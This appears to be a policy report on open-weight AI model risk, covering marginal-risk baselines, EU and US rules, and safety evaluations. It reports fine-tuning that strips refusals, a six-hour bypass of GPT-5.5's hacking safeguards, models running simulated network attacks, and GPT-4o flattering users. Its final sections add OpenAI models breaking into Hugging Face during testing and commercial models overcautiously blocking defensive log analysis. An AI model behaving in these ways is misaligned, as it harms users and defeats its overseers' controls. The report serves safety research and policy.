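The strongest objection to marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than five attacks a year on hospitals. It would refuse the first model in the example, which adds 40. But if a foreign developer publishes that model anyway, the regulator would approve ten more that add four attacks each. Together those ten would add 40 attacks a year, as many as the model it would have refused.

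The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written with experts from 30 countries, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for the calculation. A pre-AI baseline compares each new model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers have been inconsistent about which they use. In the hospital example, the tenth small release adds four attacks when measured against the post-AI baseline, but the total is by then 80 above the original 100.

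Developers can also make their releases look safer by dividing the same progress into smaller steps, as the blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* points out. The post also estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reader gave a counterexample in which it is far smaller, and the post's author agreed that the estimate had been too simple. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third could truthfully say that it had added less than three percentage points.

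Defenders of marginal risk reply that refusing one release does not remove the models people already have. The R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or only decides who can get it easily. That is a good question about a single release, but an equally capable model elsewhere does not always make a new one harmless. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the other model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. Accidents are different because a model that gives bad medical advice harms more people as more people use it, even if a competitor's advice is just as bad.

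Another reply is that society can adapt. Better computer security, or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could keep the total risk steady while models improve. Open models can help because defenders can run and modify them without asking a supplier. But Tse and colleagues say the net risk falls only if these defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers gain access to those models. An attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take months to replace old software.

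The two baselines are useful for different decisions. A post-AI baseline shows how much one developer would change the risk by holding back, which may be very little. A pre-AI baseline shows whether total risk has become too high, but no single developer can do much about that total. Stopping only the latest release would put the burden of everyone's earlier releases on one company, and its foreign competitors could carry on. To limit the total, governments would need to restrict many developers at once.

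A developer that has promised to publish all its models is choosing a series of releases, so it should compare the world with the whole series to the world without it. It cannot fairly argue that its next model adds little risk because its last one is already public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls it bad policy to judge open releases only against earlier open releases.

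### Lighter legal duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of some open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act lifts these duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A restrictive licence like Llama 4's does not fit the description of a free and open-source licence well.

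A model loses the exemption if it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. This limit makes the exemption much easier to defend, because it spares small projects the paperwork without exempting the most capable models.

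The duties may still suit open models badly. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that many standard safeguards stop working once the developer loses control of the copies, and finds significant gaps in the Act and in the code of practice that explains how to comply with it. One developer's openness may also lighten another's duties. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let companies judge their security against that of open models. This makes some sense, because a criminal gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free.

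Under the AI Act, a developer earns the exemption by publishing, so a promise to publish later brings no legal benefit. American policy may work differently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to release them. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to adopt a voluntary scheme by 1 August. Later in August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that little was known about the administration's voluntary safety review, except that it apparently left out open-weight models.

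If the review takes place before release, a developer might avoid it by declaring that it intends to publish the weights. The declaration would then increase danger, although a developer can decline a voluntary review anyway. Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, since developers cannot recall them after release. Tse and colleagues, whose co-authors include the open-model developer Z.AI, conclude that open models may need stricter danger thresholds than closed ones. State laws treat open models less favorably. California's SB 53, for example, bases its duties on a developer's computing and revenue, with no exemption for open weights.

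### Openness and concentrated power

The founders' original argument for openness was about power, and it does not depend on open models being harmless. A company that controls a model everyone relies on can decide which topics it covers, what it costs and who may use it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread these decisions among many people, who can adapt a model to their own language or rules. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis of the early debate, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified but noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness.

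Alexander trusted governments to restrain an overpowerful company. That is less reassuring if the government wants to misuse AI or depends on a few foreign suppliers for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* proposes that the EU steer its public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open-weight models. It also proposes stronger defences against misuse, because one serious incident could discredit openness altogether.

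Kapoor and colleagues, citing Widder, West and Whittaker, expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. Bostrom thought that if everyone had the same algorithms, computing power would decide who led, so influence would follow existing wealth and political power. But he also described how a small group could take control if computing power was plentiful and advanced AI needed only one more idea, by adding that idea to everyone else's published work. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called the effect of open releases on market concentration a key gap in the evidence.

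Spreading power widely has its own danger. Bostrom argued that if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the chance of avoiding disaster falls with every independent group that has it. Powerful developers might agree on limits more easily if there were fewer of them. But it might also be harder to remove one that abused its position, so people who fear tyranny more than accidents can reasonably disagree with Alexander's conclusion.

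A developer's promise to keep releasing open models matters more to the argument about concentrated power than to the argument about misuse. A criminal needs only one sufficiently capable model, and can keep it for good once someone publishes it. People who want to remain independent of the leading companies need new open models every year or so, because the old ones fall behind. A developer that publishes one powerful model and then stops therefore creates most of the danger of openness but only temporarily limits the concentration of power.

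## What tests of open-weight models show

Estimates of marginal risk are guesses unless someone has measured what a model can do and how easily outsiders can change it. OpenAI, academic researchers and the British and American governments have all run such tests since 2025.

### What a developer gives up on release

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can publish these programs along with a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

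The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models, some with special defences, and found in each at least one weakness that let them remove its safeguards while keeping most of its ability. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. A company may also weaken the refusals by accident when it adapts a model to its own harmless data, according to Tse and colleagues.

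In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models it released that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The largest open models are harder to misuse in one respect, because running and retraining them takes skill and expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But if such a group shares its altered copy, others need only the hardware to run it.

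### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested an open model's safety by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which shows little about how dangerous a determined criminal could make it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

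OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They took a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b and trained it to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

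The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also used three Chinese open models for comparison in biology: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
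|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

Even after retraining, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints. Extra training on hacking barely helped, because the model mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as wasting time and misusing its tools.

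Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They also acknowledged that many small increases could add up.

The researchers retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the Chinese models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they may have underestimated the danger because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

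Chinese open models did about as well as gpt-oss on one test of practical biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models on that test, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent requests and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 or lower, but cannot check whether either model was below OpenAI's threshold for High.

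OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It considered only suggestions that its staff could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. The review left out the possibility that a richer organisation, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a comparison between the draft and final versions of the study at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

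### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A different approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous material, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The work came from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Oxford University.

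A program searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter used a second program during the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the first had flagged. This two-step filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

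The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the best existing defences.

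The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if the researchers put it in the prompt. Another defence, which disrupts how a model processes harmful topics, prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text can also read it without a model. That is reassuring only if the reader could not have used the text without help. The tests also measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only part of what someone would need to make one.

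OpenAI had much less success with filtering. It roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this filtering. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how developers do it. Halving the material probably left gpt-oss plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it.

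### Newer safeguards

Later experiments have used medicine or biology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so the model lost less useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

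Filters make mistakes, and a model may learn from the documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a subject to a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. In its tests on biology, this method removed more of the knowledge than filtering did when some documents had the wrong labels.

The newest method also trains the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability changed little, but the model became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject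 the researchers wanted to keep.

Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack takes little training. Glarou and Jaggi trained their model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion in total, so the attacker needs only about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The attack does not restore everything at once, since even after a longer attack the model did worse on medical exam questions than one with filtering alone. But anyone able to run a large model could probably afford several times that much training.

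None of these experiments used a model close to the size of Muse Spark Open or Mistral Large 4. If the trend with size continues, the methods may work better on such models. The methods also suit some dangers more than others. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best on whole fields of science. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both need much the same knowledge.

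### Government tests of Chinese open models

Hacking is also what governments have tested most thoroughly in open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated a series of Chinese releases, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores are percentages.

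| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
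| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The open models nearly match the closed ones on science questions, but all five models score above 90%, so the test may be too easy to show a difference. The open models are well behind on the harder tests of hacking and programming.

GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

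Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. It did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

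The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

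The simulated network had no defenders and had a route built in for the attacker, so Kimi K3 would do worse against a well-run company. Still, less than a year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on their simulated networks without hints. The networks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but a 2025 finding that an open model adds little to the danger of hacking may not apply to one released in 2026.

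### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the earlier closed model that an open one matches. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer gap in overall ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own estimate, which is shorter than CAISI's.

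| Who made the estimate | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | Overall | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |

The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed, but it may have widened again. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen, and three months later the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models. Developers of both kinds of model have released newer ones since.

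When open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by several months, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals can download an equally capable model. A shorter gap leaves less time to fix them.

The gap also affects how much danger an open release adds, but the effect depends on the attacker. Someone who can get past a closed model's safeguards already has a better model than Kimi K3, so its release adds little for them. UK AISI's experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests in six hours, Transformer reports. OpenAI says it has dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

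For an attacker who cannot defeat those safeguards, Kimi K3 was an improvement on GLM-5.2, the best open model already available, because it got six steps further on average. Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts can make do with a less reliable model. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models that UK AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

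### Recorded misuse and benefits

The clearest evidence of harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also published thousands of text models with their safeguards removed, and researchers have found some trained specifically for malicious tasks. The existence of these text models shows that people want them, but not how much harm they have done.

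A short list of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model cannot see who uses it or trace an attack back to the model. A closed model's developer can search its records and publish what it finds, so closed models may appear in more reports even if criminals prefer open ones. Closed models can also do harm without any criminal involved, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing.

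Hugging Face's response to that attack is the best-documented case of an open model helping defenders. The company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company's systems.

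Hugging Face benefited from the same permissiveness that worried CAISI, because a model that rarely refuses hacking work is useful to both attackers and defenders. The company said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Access programme, but defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

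Open weights also help safety researchers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and UK AISI says some of its research needs access to weights. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss tests, but now that the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can test gpt-oss and publish the results without asking OpenAI.

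### Do nonprofit or open developers test more?

The evidence is too limited to tell whether nonprofit control or a commitment to openness leads to more testing before release. The published cases differ in too many other ways.

Wallace and colleagues found that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, tested for misuse mainly by measuring refusals. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, went further with gpt-oss, but no public evidence connects the decision to do so to the nonprofit. METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, which advises management, and METR does not mention the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, since a disaster involving its first open language model in years would have badly damaged its main business.

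Z.AI, a listed company that regularly releases open weights, reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. It may have run such tests without publishing them. For its next version, GLM-5.3, it described testing by outside partners before it released the weights. The company disclosed very different amounts about two models released within months of each other, so its commitment to openness cannot explain the difference.

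The Transformer article *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* claims that Chinese developers have much worse safety practices than American ones. CAISI's results on refusals give that some support, but they measure how a finished model behaves, not how much its developer tested it. They also compare open Chinese models with closed American ones, so they cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of openness.

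EleutherAI is nonprofit and open, and it helped produce some of the best research on lasting safeguards. Its models are too small to pose the dangers that OpenAI tested for, so it has never had to decide whether to withhold a model that might be dangerous. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open models. Until developers share such thresholds and report the same tests, a long safety report may show only that a company is willing to publish one.
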